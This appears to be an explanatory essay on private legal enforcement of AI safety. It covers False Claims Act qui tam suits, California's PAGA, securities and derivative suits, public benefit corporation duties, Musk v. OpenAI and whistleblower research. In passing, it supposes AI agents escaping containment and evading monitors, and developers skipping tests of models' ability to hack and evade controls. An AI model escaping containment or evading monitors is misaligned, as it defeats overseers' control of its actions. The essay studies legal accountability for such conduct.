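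The Justice Department defends the provisions, as it did in *Zafirov*, although William Barr, then one of its senior lawyers, argued in a 1989 memo that they were unconstitutional. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, has taken Barr's side in the Fifth Circuit. According to Dinsmore's *In Zafirov, 11th Circuit Upholds FCA Qui Tam Provisions Under Appointments Clause*, Justices Thomas, Kavanaugh and Barrett said in 2023 that there were "substantial arguments" against qui tam. The Court, which needs four votes to accept a case, declined in May 2026 to hear one that would have let it settle the question.

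### A false safety certification

The existing act could apply to AI safety if a developer lied to a government customer. Suppose a developer sells a federal agency a year's use of a model for $24 million and sends an invoice for $2 million each month. The contract requires the developer to test every version before delivery for its ability to hack and to evade controls. The developer certifies on each invoice that it has done this. An engineer knows that the developer skipped the tests all year.

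The engineer would first have to prove that the claims were false, which is easy here because the developer either ran the tests or did not. A promise of "appropriate safeguards" would be much harder to disprove. If the invoices had not mentioned testing, the engineer could still argue that they were misleading half-truths. The Supreme Court accepted that theory in *Universal Health Services v. Escobar* (2016) for claims that make specific statements about a service but omit a violation of an important requirement.

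The developer must also have known that the claims were false, deliberately avoided finding out, or recklessly disregarded the truth. In *Schutte v. SuperValu* (2023), the Supreme Court held that this depends on what the defendant actually believed, not on whether a lawyer can later find a reasonable reading of the rule. If OpenAI's ambiguous safeguard clause in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute had been a term in a federal contract, its lawyers' present reading would not have settled whether the company knew its claims were false. Pre-release messages showing how its staff understood the clause would have been better evidence, and an insider might have had them.

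Materiality is often the hardest element to prove. A violation is material if it could have affected the government's decision to pay. Calling a term a condition of payment helps show materiality but is not enough to prove it. Under *Escobar*, if the government pays in full despite knowing about the violation, that is strong evidence that the term was not material. An agency with few alternatives, such as the Pentagon, which relies on Grok, might well keep paying for a model after learning that the developer had skipped a test.

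The last element is the government's loss, usually the difference between the value of what it paid for and the value of what it got. The model may have worked perfectly well without the tests. The amounts below count the 12 invoices as 12 false claims:

| Agency's loss | What the developer owes | Relator's share (15–30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0.17–0.34 million | $25,000–100,000 |
| 10% of the price | $7.4–7.5 million | $1.1–2.3 million |
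| The whole price | $72.2–72.3 million | $10.8–21.7 million |

A court might treat the whole price as lost if an untested model was of no use to the agency, for instance because the agency's rules forbade using one. Otherwise the engineer's lawyers would need an expert to estimate how much less an untested model is worth than a tested one, and untested models have no established market price.

Cybersecurity cases suggest that such a claim could succeed. The Department of Justice's *False Claims Act Settlements and Judgments Exceed $6.8B in Fiscal Year 2025* lists contractors that knowingly violate cybersecurity requirements among the department's targets. In 2022 the rocket-engine maker Aerojet Rocketdyne paid $9 million to settle a suit by its former head of cybersecurity, who alleged that it had won federal contracts while hiding how far it fell short of the security rules. The government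 had declined to join the suit, and he received $2.61 million. In 2025 the gene-sequencing company Illumina paid $9.8 million over allegations that it had sold federal agencies machines with security flaws. The department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had hacked the machines. A relator could likewise sue an AI developer before its model harmed anyone.

Qui tam suits don't help if the government's contract has no safety terms, or if the developer deceives only the public. Hiding an incident from a regulator also does not count as a false claim. In *Simoneaux v. DuPont* (2016), an employee alleged that the company had avoided a fine by failing to report a gas leak to the EPA. The Fifth Circuit held that a fine nobody has yet imposed is not money owed to the government. The same reasoning would apply to a federal version of SB 53's reporting duty. The remedy under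 the act is money, so a relator who wins cannot make the developer run the missing tests. About 30 states, including California and New York, have similar acts covering their own spending.

### A share of a civil penalty

A legislature could avoid these limits by letting a relator sue for the civil penalties in an AI safety law and keep part of them. California's Private Attorneys General Act (PAGA), in force since 2004, does this in employment law. It lets an employee sue for penalties that previously only the state could collect, even if the violation cost the state nothing. The usual penalty is $100 per employee per pay period, so a business with 1,000 workers and 26 paydays a year could owe $2.6 million a year for one kind of violation.

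An employee has to notify the state's labor agency first and can sue if it does not take up the case within about two months. In practice this is a weak screen. California's budget analysts reported in 2016 that the state had reviewed or investigated fewer than 1% of the notices. Businesses complained that lawyers used trivial errors, such as a mistake on a pay stub, to extract settlements, and they put a measure to repeal PAGA on the November 2024 ballot. They withdrew it after the legislature agreed to these changes, among others:

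- An employee can generally sue only over kinds of violation that he or she personally suffered. Before, suffering one kind was enough to sue over all of them.
- Employees get 35% of the penalties instead of 25%, and the state gets the rest.
- An employer that took all reasonable steps to comply before receiving a notice pays at most 15% of the penalty. One that takes them within 60 days afterward pays at most 30%.
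- A judge can order the employer to stop the violation.

The last two changes would suit an AI law well. A discount for reasonable steps would reward developers that audit themselves, and court orders would add a remedy missing from SB 53's enforcement clause. The first change would make an AI version of the law useless, because skipping a safety test does not injure the employees who know about it. The legislature would have to let employees sue over violations they know about, even if they were not injured.

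A qui tam law would also have to offer more money. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so a 35% share would be $350,000. If the developer qualified for the 15% cap, the penalty would fall to $150,000 and the share to $52,500. Few well-paid researchers would risk their careers for that, and those who own company stock could lose more from a fall in its value than they gained from the suit.

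PAGA's standing rule works in California's courts but has failed in federal court. In *Magadia v. Wal-Mart* (2021), the Ninth Circuit held that a worker could not sue over violations that had not harmed him. The court found PAGA too different from traditional qui tam for *Stevens* to apply, partly because the state keeps so little control once a suit has begun. A California AI statute could avoid this problem by giving the attorney general the powers that the Justice Department has under the False Claims Act. But an attorney general who sided with a developer could then end the case.

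A federal law that imposed penalties when the government had lost nothing would raise a further question about standing, because *Stevens* was about a claim for damages. The nearest precedent involves a patent law that used to let anyone sue a company for marking a product with a false patent number and keep half the penalty. In 2010 a federal appeals court let a patent lawyer sue Brooks Brothers over bow ties marked with patents that had expired in the 1950s. The court held that breaking the law injured the government and that this injury was enough to give him standing. The Supreme Court has not ruled on the question.

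The patent law also shows the risks of bounties. Because the penalty could apply to every item sold, lawyers searched shops for expired patent numbers and filed hundreds of suits in about a year. Anyone could find these violations by reading a label, and no government office screened the suits. In 2011 Congress restricted private suits to competitors that had suffered an injury and stopped treating expired patents as a violation. A bounty for missing headings in published safety frameworks would invite similar suits. Far fewer people would pursue a bounty for evidence that a developer had secretly skipped its own tests, since most of them would need to have worked there.

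## Suits by investors and donors

Shareholders can sue an AI developer under existing law, even if they never worked there. Federal law lets people recover money they lost by trading on a company's false statement. A financial loss is an injury in fact, so these plaintiffs rarely have trouble establishing standing. But in *Blue Chip Stamps v. Manor Drug Stores* (1975), the Supreme Court limited the cause of action to people who bought or sold the company's securities. Someone who held the same shares throughout has no claim, and neither does someone who was only endangered by the company's product.

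### From a false statement to a settlement

On May 19, 2026, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said that the Gemini 3.5 Pro model would arrive in June. On July 16, Bloomberg reported that it was months behind schedule. Bot Mutiny's *Alphabet Gemini 3.5 Pro Lawsuit Alleges Misleading Timing* (2026) describes the suit that a shareholder, Chris Stewart, filed against Google's parent company, Alphabet, on October 2. Stewart alleges that Alphabet hid disappointing training results, and he wants to represent everyone who bought its securities between May 19 and July 16 and lost money.

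Most such suits rely on section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The plaintiff has to prove that the company made a false or misleading statement that mattered to investors, that it did so knowingly or recklessly, and that investors lost money when the truth came out. Few investors lose enough to sue alone, so one sues on behalf of a class. The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 controls much of what happens next:

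1. **Lead plaintiff.** The first plaintiff has 20 days to publish a notice, and other investors then have 60 days to ask to lead the case. The judge normally picks the one with the largest loss, because Congress wanted big investors, not lawyers, to be in charge. In a pension fund's suit over Microsoft's statements about its AI business, this deadline was August 11, according to Levine (2026), in *Microsoft AI Class Action Lawsuit*.
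2. **Motion to dismiss.** The company asks the judge to end the case, and until the judge decides, the plaintiffs usually can't demand any documents. Their complaint must identify each false statement and give facts that support a "strong inference" of intent or recklessness. Lawyers rely on news reports, official investigations and former employees.
3. **Class certification.** The judge decides whether the investors can sue as a group. Under *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the court can presume that they all relied on the statement, because the market price reflected it.
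4. **Settlement.** Only 22 federal suits, or 0.4%, reached trial between 1997 and 2025, according to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings*. Nearly all the others end in dismissal or in a settlement that a judge has to approve.

The motion to dismiss would be the hardest step in a case about AI safety, because an investor who suspects that a developer skipped its own tests needs detailed facts about those tests before the court will allow discovery.

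### What investors can challenge

Investors can challenge what a company told the market about safety, but not the safety decision itself. Suppose a listed developer announces that it tests agents only in isolated environments, and its shares fall when the public learns that this was untrue. People who bought shares in between may have a claim. They would have none if the developer had admitted that its containment was poor, however dangerous the tests were, or if the news hadn't affected the share price. Because the remedy is damages, winning would not force the developer to improve its containment.

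Courts dismiss claims over vague assurances, such as a statement that safety is the company's priority. The safety frameworks that SB 53 requires are more specific, so a false statement in a listed company's framework could support a securities claim.

Warnings about risk give a company some protection. Anthropic's registration statement, which it had to file before selling shares to the public, has more than 90 pages of such warnings and mentions "existential risks to humanity", according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. But a company can mislead investors by describing something that has already happened as a possibility. In 2023 the Ninth Circuit let investors sue Facebook for warning that outsiders might misuse its users' data when it allegedly knew that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica already had.

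The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, was less receptive in May 2026. According to Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Filings* (2026), it upheld the dismissal of a suit against the clothing retailer Gap, which had warned that it might misjudge demand. The court reasoned that every clothing retailer faces that risk, and contrasted it with risks tied to particular events. A developer that warned its agents "could" escape after some already had would be in a position more like Facebook's than Gap's.

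No investor appears to have sued a frontier AI developer over its statements about catastrophic risk. The closest case may be one that shareholders brought against Tesla in August 2025, alleging that it had concealed how dangerous its self-driving taxis were. Investors filed 15 AI-related class actions in the first half of 2026, almost as many as in all of 2025. Cornerstone Research classifies seven of them as concerning AI development and five as involving data centers. The suits against Alphabet and Microsoft are about launch dates and business performance.

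A suit against Boeing shows how hard such a case can be even after a public accident. After two of its 737 MAX planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, Boeing assured the public that safety came first. In January 2024 a panel blew off another 737 MAX in flight, and the share price fell. Investors led by Rhode Island's treasurer sued. In July 2026 the Fourth Circuit held that they could not proceed as a class, because their expert had not explained how to calculate the amount by which the alleged falsehoods had inflated the share price on any given day. An AI developer's investors would have to make the same calculation for a share price that also moves with new models and rumors about competitors' models.

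### Anthropic's share offering

Until recently, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares, which helps explain the lack of cases. Anthropic priced its initial public offering on November 18, at $83 a share for 980 million shares, or about $81 billion, and trading was due to begin the next day (Anthropic, 2026). OpenAI has put off its offering, probably until 2027, according to *Anthropic Is Pressing on With Thursday IPO, Despite a Spooked Market* (Barmann, 2026). OpenAI's private investors can sue for fraud individually, but a class action would be difficult because the *Basic* presumption of reliance applies only where there is an efficient public market.

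Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 gives people who buy newly offered shares a stronger claim. They have to prove only that the registration statement contained an important falsehood or omission and that their shares came from that offering, not that the company meant to deceive anyone. The company can reduce the damages by proving that the price fell for another reason, such as the current slump in AI stocks. If every buyer had a valid claim and Anthropic could not prove another cause, it could owe up to $980 million in damages for each dollar the price fell below $83.

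Most offerings never lead to such a suit. Cornerstone Research found that the suits that are filed typically come about 306 days after the offering. For Anthropic, that would be in September 2027.

### What the suits recover

Of the federal suits that investors filed from 2015 to 2022, judges had dismissed 54% by the end of 2025 and 39% had settled. AI-related suits from 2021 and 2022 survived more often than others, but there were only 14 of them, and those from 2023 did worse than average. The figures for settlements come from Cornerstone Research's *Securities Class Action Settlements* and, for 2026, from Brien, De Jarnette and French (2026), in *Securities Class Action Trends*:

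| | 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| New suits | 207 | 121 |
| Settlements | 74 | 39 |
| Total value of settlements | $3.0 billion | $2.2 billion |
| Median settlement | $17.3 million | $20 million |
| Median share of estimated losses recovered | 6.5% | 5.4% |

The estimated losses are a rough measure of what plaintiffs might claim, not of what investors actually lost. Settlements in larger cases are a smaller share of the estimate. In 2025, the median settlement was only 3% of estimated losses in cases where they exceeded $1 billion, as they easily could for a leading AI company.

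Plaintiffs' lawyers received $797 million in fees and expenses in 2025, according to *Recent Trends in Securities Class Action Litigation* by Flores, Starykh and Velikova. That is about 27% of the $2.9 billion in settlements they counted. After fees, a typical class therefore gets back around five cents for each dollar of estimated loss.

The median settlement in 2025 took 3.5 years. Dismissals are quicker, with a median of 1.5 years in the first half of 2026, but the company still has to pay its own lawyers. There seems to be no annual count of defense costs, because companies and their insurers rarely disclose them. Insurance often covers the defense and the settlement under a single limit, so money spent on the defense can leave less for investors.

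### Who pays, and whether anyone is deterred

The best-known objection to these suits is that they are circular. The company or its insurer pays the settlement, so shareholders bear most of the cost, and many of them are also members of the class. Suppose a company pays $100 million to settle and the plaintiffs' lawyers receive $27 million of it. A pension fund that owns 1% of the company and suffered 1% of the class's losses gets $730,000, but its stake in the company loses about $1 million in value, so the suit leaves it about $270,000 worse off. If an insurer pays, the fund bears part of the cost through the premiums of every company it invests in.

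The people who made the false statements rarely pay. Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner searched 25 years of securities and corporate cases and found only 13 in which outside directors of public companies had paid with their own money.

The objection is weaker for a share offering. If people overpay for new shares because of a false registration statement, the company has their money, and damages return some of it. Anthropic sold about $79 billion of the shares in its offering, and existing shareholders sold the rest.

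Circular payments might still be worthwhile if they discouraged fraud. Some of the better evidence comes from a 1999 Ninth Circuit decision that made securities suits harder to bring in the western states. The accounting researcher Justin Hopkins compared companies there with companies elsewhere and found that misreporting increased where the threat of a suit had fallen. This suggests that the suits deter fraud, at least in accounting, where an auditor or a later correction can expose a false number. A false claim about how well a developer supervises its agents is less likely to be exposed.

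A fall in its share price may deter a company more than the lawsuit does. Jonathan Karpoff, Scott Lee and Gerald Martin estimated that companies caught falsifying their accounts lost over seven times as much from damage to their reputation as from legal penalties. But when Karpoff and co-authors studied companies that had broken environmental laws, they found no significant reputational loss beyond the legal penalties. Customers and investors punish a company for cheating them, but they seem much less concerned about harm to strangers. A badly contained AI agent mostly endangers strangers, so investors may not do much to discipline its developer.

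### Private suits compared with regulators

Two studies compared countries to find out whether private suits or regulators do more for stock markets, and reached different answers. In *What Works in Securities Laws?* (2006), Rafael La Porta, Florencio Lopez-de-Silanes and Andrei Shleifer asked lawyers in 49 countries how their law would treat an imaginary share offering. Stock markets were larger in countries with strict disclosure rules and laws that made it easier for investors to recover their losses. The regulator's legal powers made little difference.

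Howell Jackson and Mark Roe objected that a regulator's formal powers are a poor guide to how much it does. In *Public and Private Enforcement of Securities Laws* (2009), they measured each regulator's staff relative to the country's population and its budget relative to the economy. By these measures, public enforcement mattered about as much as disclosure and more than investors' right to sue.

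Neither study can establish causation, since a country with a large stock market can afford a large regulator. Both also measure the size and activity of markets, which have little to do with AI safety. Jackson and Roe's point about resources still applies, because an attorney general with the sole power to enforce SB 53 but very few lawyers to spare is a weak regulator despite that power.

Private suits could compensate when a regulator does less. Law360's *Midyear Trends, Takeaways as Securities Class Actions Surge* (2026) describes a rise in filings in 2026. But the federal Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has made such suits easier for companies to avoid. In September 2025 it announced that it would no longer hold up a share offering because the company requires investors to take their claims to arbitration, which can rule out class actions. Delaware, where most large American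 companies are incorporated, amended its corporate law that year in a way that seems to forbid such requirements.

### Suits on the company's behalf

Shareholders can challenge a safety decision more directly with a derivative suit, in which they sue the directors on behalf of the company. Under Delaware law, directors are liable if they make no good-faith effort to monitor the company's central risks, or if they knowingly ignore warnings that the company is breaking the law. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), three people had died after eating contaminated ice cream, and the maker's board had no system for overseeing food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the shareholder's suit go ahead.

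In 2021, Boeing's directors settled a similar suit over the two 737 MAX crashes for $237.5 million, which came from their insurers. The company also agreed to add a director with aviation safety experience and to create an ombudsman program for employees. Those changes affected how Boeing makes safety decisions, which damages for misled investors would not have done.

Delaware law also lets shareholders gather evidence before they sue. If they show a credible basis for suspecting wrongdoing, they can inspect board minutes and similar records, though the state narrowed this right in 2025. Minutes could show whether an AI developer's directors ever discussed escaped agents, but they would not contain the engineers' messages or test logs.

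The duty is hard to breach. Directors who receive regular safety reports and then make a bad decision are usually not liable, because Delaware judges don't second-guess lawful business risks. SB 53 helps shareholders somewhat, because a large developer that departs from its safety framework is breaking the law, and a board that knows about the departure cannot treat it as an ordinary business risk.

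Shareholders have already brought derivative suits over AI. Law360's *Alphabet Board Accused Of Ignoring 'Blazing Red' AI Flags* describes one alleging that Alphabet's directors let the company mislead the public and train its models unlawfully on creative works, images and voiceprints. That suit concerns copyright and privacy, but a shareholder could bring the same kind of claim against directors who ignored warnings about containment.

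### Enforcing a public benefit

Anthropic and OpenAI's for-profit arm are public benefit corporations, companies with a stated social purpose. Delaware law requires their directors to balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the stated purpose. Anthropic's purpose is the responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit, so a reckless release might seem to violate this duty.

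Only shareholders can sue over the balancing duty, which excludes customers and people whom a company's models might harm. The plaintiffs must together hold at least 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offering price, 24,097 Anthropic shares would be enough, so its listing made it possible for thousands of investors to sue, including moderately wealthy individuals and small pension funds. OpenAI is still unlisted, so its shareholders need the full 2%, which would have been worth $10 billion at its October 2025 valuation of $500 billion.

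Even a qualifying shareholder would probably lose. The law treats the directors as having met the duty if they were informed, had no conflict of interest, and reached a decision that some person of sound judgment could approve. No Delaware court appears to have found a breach of that duty.

Anthropic also has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has no financial stake in the company and can generally elect and remove most of the board, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic (ANT) Stock Price, News & Analysis*. The trust can replace directors who neglect safety without proving a case in court, while ordinary shareholders have little power to replace them.

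### *Musk v. OpenAI*

OpenAI began as a charity, and charities have no owners. Donors have given their money away, and the public is too large and vague a group to bring a suit, so the law mainly relies on attorneys general to hold charities to their purposes. California also lets some insiders sue, along with people who have a contractual or property interest in the charity's assets, and the attorney general can authorize others to sue.

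Elon Musk helped found OpenAI and gave it $38 million, according to Ars Technica's *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees* (2026), or about $44 million, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. In August 2024 he sued OpenAI and two of its other founders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, in federal court, alleging that they had abandoned the charity's mission to enrich themselves. He went to trial on two claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment.

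OpenAI argued that Musk lacked standing because he had given some of the money through intermediaries, including a fund that distributes its donors' gifts. In January 2026, Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers rejected the argument, reasoning that otherwise many charitable trusts would be harder to enforce. Large donors often give through such funds, so the ruling could matter to many other charities. A plaintiff must still have given money for a particular purpose, so someone who merely believed in OpenAI's mission could not have brought the case.

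After a three-week trial, the jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. It answered only the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). California gives such plaintiffs three years to sue, and the jury found that Musk had known of the restructuring plans as early as 2021. The verdict was advisory, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers accepted it the same day, May 18, citing substantial evidence, as WNYC's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* reports. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal, according to Fortune (2026).

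The trial therefore did not settle whether OpenAI had betrayed its purpose. According to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*, the jury also did not consider OpenAI's argument that Musk had forfeited his claims by trying to hire away its staff for a rival company. That argument illustrates a general difficulty with suits by donors. Few people have given an AI developer enough money to justify a lawsuit of this size, and those who have may want to compete with it.

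### The attorneys general and OpenAI's restructuring

The attorneys general of California and Delaware had more influence on OpenAI's structure than Musk did, and they never went to trial. OpenAI operates in California and is incorporated in Delaware, so it had to satisfy both offices before reorganizing its for-profit business. Dozens of California nonprofits urged Attorney General Bonta to protect the charity's assets but had no right to a decision from him.

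In October 2025 OpenAI signed a memorandum of understanding with California, and Delaware issued a statement of no objection. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the new public benefit corporation and kept the power to appoint and remove its directors. On safety and security questions, those directors must consider only the company's mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. A safety committee of the nonprofit's board can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

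These terms cover the safety decision itself, which securities law does not. They are also stricter than the ordinary balancing duty, under which directors can trade some safety for profit. But although the committee can stop a release, it has no duty to stop any particular one. Bonta's lawsuit over the Hugging Face intrusion, filed a year later, does not appear to rely on charity law. The public has no right to enforce the memorandum, so if OpenAI broke its terms, an outsider could only ask the attorney general to act.

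## How often insiders take part

Nearly every lawsuit described so far depends on somebody learning what happened inside a company. Test logs, monitoring alerts and staff warnings are kept internal, and a private plaintiff usually has to describe a violation in some detail before a judge will make the company hand over documents. Hugging Face could see the intrusion into its own systems, but if a developer skips a test, outsiders will probably never know unless an insider (a current or former employee, contractor or officer) tells them.

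Insiders can tip off a regulator or a journalist, give evidence in someone else's lawsuit, or sue. Most research on how often they do these things concerns fraud, so it is only a rough guide to what an AI developer's staff would do about a safety violation.

### Who exposes corporate fraud

Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 2,171 shareholder class actions from 1996 to 2004. They kept the suits against American companies with at least $750 million in assets, then removed those that judges had dismissed, that had settled for less than $3 million or that seemed unfounded. This left 216 alleged frauds. They searched about 800 news articles for each one to find out who had set off the scandal, which was not always the person the press called the whistleblower. At Enron, for example, they credited the Texas edition of the *Wall Street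 Journal* rather than the executive Sherron Watkins.

In 64 cases the company itself revealed the problem, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Employees exposed 17% of the other 152, more than any other group. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, exposed 14.5%, and journalists and industry regulators 13% each. The SEC, the federal securities regulator, exposed 7%.

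The law firms that bring securities suits exposed 3% of the frauds, although they can earn large fees from a successful case. Dyck and colleagues concluded that private litigation can't stop fraud unless other people help bring it to light. A citizen suit clause in an AI law would probably depend on such help too.

The 17% figure is probably too low, because an employee who secretly tipped off a reporter would count as a journalist's discovery. Advocates for whistleblowers often quote a much higher figure. *AI Whistleblowing Law* (Ganz and Koch, 2026) says that whistleblower protections bring 40% of fraud to light, compared with 16.5% for internal audits. Those numbers appear to come from a survey of fraud examiners that also counted tips from customers and suppliers. Employees supplied only about half of the tips, so the two estimates are closer than they look.

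### The effect of a reward

Hospitals and drugmakers do much of their business with the government, so an employee who exposes fraud there can often bring a qui tam suit and keep part of the recovery. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in healthcare but only 14% of those in other industries.

The researchers tested several other explanations for the gap. Healthcare had fewer frivolous suits, which suggests that rewards did not merely encourage people to make things up. Employees in regulated industries as a whole were no more likely to come forward. Companies with fewer layers of management had more whistleblowers, perhaps because staff there see more of what executives do, but this did not explain the gap.

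Judging by the percentages, employees exposed fewer than ten healthcare frauds in the whole sample, so one case more or less would change the 41% by about five percentage points. But the comparison group includes defense contractors, whose employees can also bring qui tam suits, which would make the effect of rewards look smaller than it is.

Protection from retaliation seemed to have less effect. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 gave employees of listed companies new protections, and the study found no sign that more of them came forward afterward. But the sample ended in 2004, so the law had little time to make a difference.

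### Insiders and outsiders in qui tam suits

"Professional" relators, outsiders who investigate companies and sue repeatedly, filed nearly a fifth of the qui tam suits David Freeman Engstrom studied, according to Stanford Law School. *Harnessing the Private Attorney General* (Engstrom 2012) reports that professional relators won less often than first-time relators but recovered much more when they won.

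Some one-time relators are competitors or customers, so insiders may not have filed all of the other four-fifths. Tushnet (2012), in *Empirics on qui tam relators as private AGs*, highlighted Engstrom's finding that competitors often succeed but recover little, perhaps because the suit is part of a larger business dispute. Rival AI developers might use such a law in the same way. Becker's Hospital Review's *4 Trends in Recently Unsealed False Claims Cases* gives a direct figure for insiders, about 80%, but it covers only 18 healthcare cases. Engstrom's data left out roughly 3,000 suits still under seal, some probably because the relator still worked for the defendant.

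*Whither Whistleblowing?* (Engstrom 2014) reports that managers who sue are more likely to succeed than ordinary staff, presumably because they see more of the organization. At an AI developer, a junior engineer might know that a test never ran, while the head of the safety team would also know who decided to skip it and what the board was told. But senior people often have skills that are valuable only in one industry, so they may fear retaliation more.

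Outsiders seem to be filing more of the suits than they used to. The Federal Bar Association's *Qui Tam News* (2026) quotes Brenna Jenny, a Justice Department official, attributing the recent rise in enforcement partly to data mining by relators and by the department itself. The Anti-Fraud Coalition's *The Unconventional Relator* lists a $9 million recovery from a roofing company whose affiliates had applied for separate loans when together they were too big to qualify, which an outsider can find in loan records without talking to an employee.

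Environmental citizen suits need insiders less because companies' own monitoring reports often prove the violation, but no public database shows which safety tests an AI developer ran or how often its agents got around their monitors.

### The SEC's reward program

In 2010 Congress told the SEC to pay for tips about securities violations. If a tip leads to sanctions of more than $1 million, the whistleblower gets 10 to 30% of the money the SEC collects. The SEC alone decides whether to bring a case, and a whistleblower who disagrees gets no right to sue in its place. Outsiders can claim a reward for original analysis of public information, but in 2017 the SEC said about 62% of the people it had paid were current or former insiders.

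*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC's whistleblower program had awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 people by mid-2025. The average award was about $5 million, though a single award of $279 million in 2023 accounts for an eighth of the total. Most tips earn no award. The SEC received nearly 25,000 tips in fiscal year 2024, up from about 3,000 in 2012, and made awards to 47 people. Two people submitted more than 14,000 of the 2024 tips.

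More tips do not always mean better enforcement. Engstrom points out that if tips increase but an agency's staff does not, the agency has to ignore some tips or check each one less carefully, and wrongdoers may become less likely to get caught. An attorney general's office with a handful of lawyers working on AI could reach that point quickly.

Whistleblowers seem to make a difference once a case is under way. In a 2018 study, Andrew Call and three co-authors matched employees' complaints with federal enforcement actions over false financial reports. Actions involving a whistleblower started sooner and ended with larger penalties and longer prison sentences. This may be partly because employees are more willing to report serious frauds, which would draw heavier penalties anyway.

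The program already applies to AI companies that mislead investors. An employee of newly listed Anthropic who knew of a false safety claim in its registration statement could report it and might earn a reward. The program would not cover a report about a dangerous test that the company had described honestly.

### Unnamed witnesses

Insiders also help investors' lawyers, who interview former employees and describe them in the complaint without naming them. Judges then ask whether a person in that job would have known what the complaint attributes to them.

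*City of Livonia v. Boeing* (2013) shows what can go wrong when a complaint relies on an unnamed source. Investors alleged that Boeing had promised its new 787 would fly on schedule when it already knew the plane had failed stress tests. They described their source as a Boeing engineer with direct access to the results. He turned out to have worked for a contractor, and he denied most of what the complaint attributed to him. The investors lost, and the federal appeals court in Chicago told the trial judge to consider penalties for their lawyers.

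A suit over an AI developer's tests could easily depend on one engineer in the same way. This is less of a problem under the False Claims Act, because the plaintiff, called a relator, is usually the person with the knowledge, and the Justice Department can check the allegations before the company sees them.

### What whistleblowers want and what they lose

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies* (Beri and Baker, 2026) examines 30 cases drawn at random from two lists of notable whistleblowers, dating from 1978 to 2020. At least 27 of the 30 whistleblowers were insiders. One of the few outsiders was Erin Brockovich, who investigated polluted groundwater in California.

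At least 87% of the whistleblowers seemed to have acted partly for moral reasons, and money was a motive in 27% of the cases. Employers or others retaliated in 57 to 67% of the cases (the facts are unclear in some), and about half of the whistleblowers damaged their careers. Four received death threats. Everyone in the sample became well known and succeeded in getting the story out, so these figures are weak evidence about people who gave up or never spoke.

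Whistleblowers in the fraud cases suffered similar harm. Dyck and colleagues found that more than a third of the employees hid their identities. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. The rewards were very uneven. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million from qui tam settlements, after waiting five to ten years. About a third of the named employees may have come forward to avoid liability for the fraud. AI staff have less reason to fear liability, because SB 53's fines fall on the developer.

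A small reward can discourage reporting. Engstrom describes an experiment in which people who considered the misconduct minor were less likely to report it for a low payment than for none, perhaps because the money made a moral choice feel like a poorly paid transaction. A share of an SB 53 fine would also be small. A single fine could not exceed $1 million, and the SEC pays whistleblowers only when sanctions exceed that amount, so under its rules they would receive nothing.

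Most insiders report to their employer first. About 83% of the employees to whom the SEC had paid awards had first reported the problem internally or understood that a supervisor or the compliance department knew of it, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How External Whistleblower Rewards Affect Internal Reporting* (2018). A written internal warning helps a later plaintiff because it makes it hard for the company to claim that it acted in good faith, but reporting internally is risky for the employee. In *Digital Realty Trust v. Somers* (2018), the Supreme Court held that the 2010 Dodd-Frank Act protects only whistleblowers who have already reported to the SEC, so an employee who reports a problem only to a manager must rely on other laws.

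Insiders can also be slow. Two-thirds of the whistleblowers in Beri and Baker's sample made their first report within a year of discovering the problem, but half of those reports went to someone inside the organization. Continuing wrongdoing with a known end date typically lasted about three years. An AI developer may release several new models in that time.

### Why AI developers are a harder case

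A frontier developer's safety staff is small, and only a few people may know the details of a particular test. If one of them sends those details to the state, the company can probably guess who it was, even if the state never reveals the name. At a hospital chain, hundreds of people might have seen the same false bills, so a source would probably be harder to identify.

High pay gives insiders more to lose. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for Anthropic's engineers at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57% of it in equity. An engineer who lost the job could lose $245,000 to $317,000 a year in equity alone, and existing statutes don't specify whether a successful retaliation suit would recover it. Many AI workers also depend on their employer for a visa, so if they lost their jobs, they might have to leave the country before a court heard their case.

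Confidentiality agreements can keep people quiet after they leave. In May 2024 the public learned that OpenAI had been pressing departing employees to sign broad promises not to criticize it, or else lose equity they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign, although he said the equity was worth about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI apologized and said it would not enforce the terms. Bullock and Arnold observe that OpenAI's assurance did not change the law that allowed such contracts, and that the threat of a lawsuit can deter people even if the company would lose.

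The hardest problem is that a dangerous decision may be legal. Bullock and Arnold imagine a company whose tests show that users could get its new model to plan and carry out devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to evade, releases the model and misrepresents the test results. When Bullock and Arnold wrote this in 2025, it was doubtful whether such a company would have broken any law, so an employee who told the government might have had no protection.

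SB 53 now forbids some false statements about catastrophic risk, but it might not cover this example. The imagined attacks would cause tens of millions of dollars in damage, far below the act's billion-dollar threshold. The employee would have a better case if the company had also broken a promise in its safety framework or deceived its customers.

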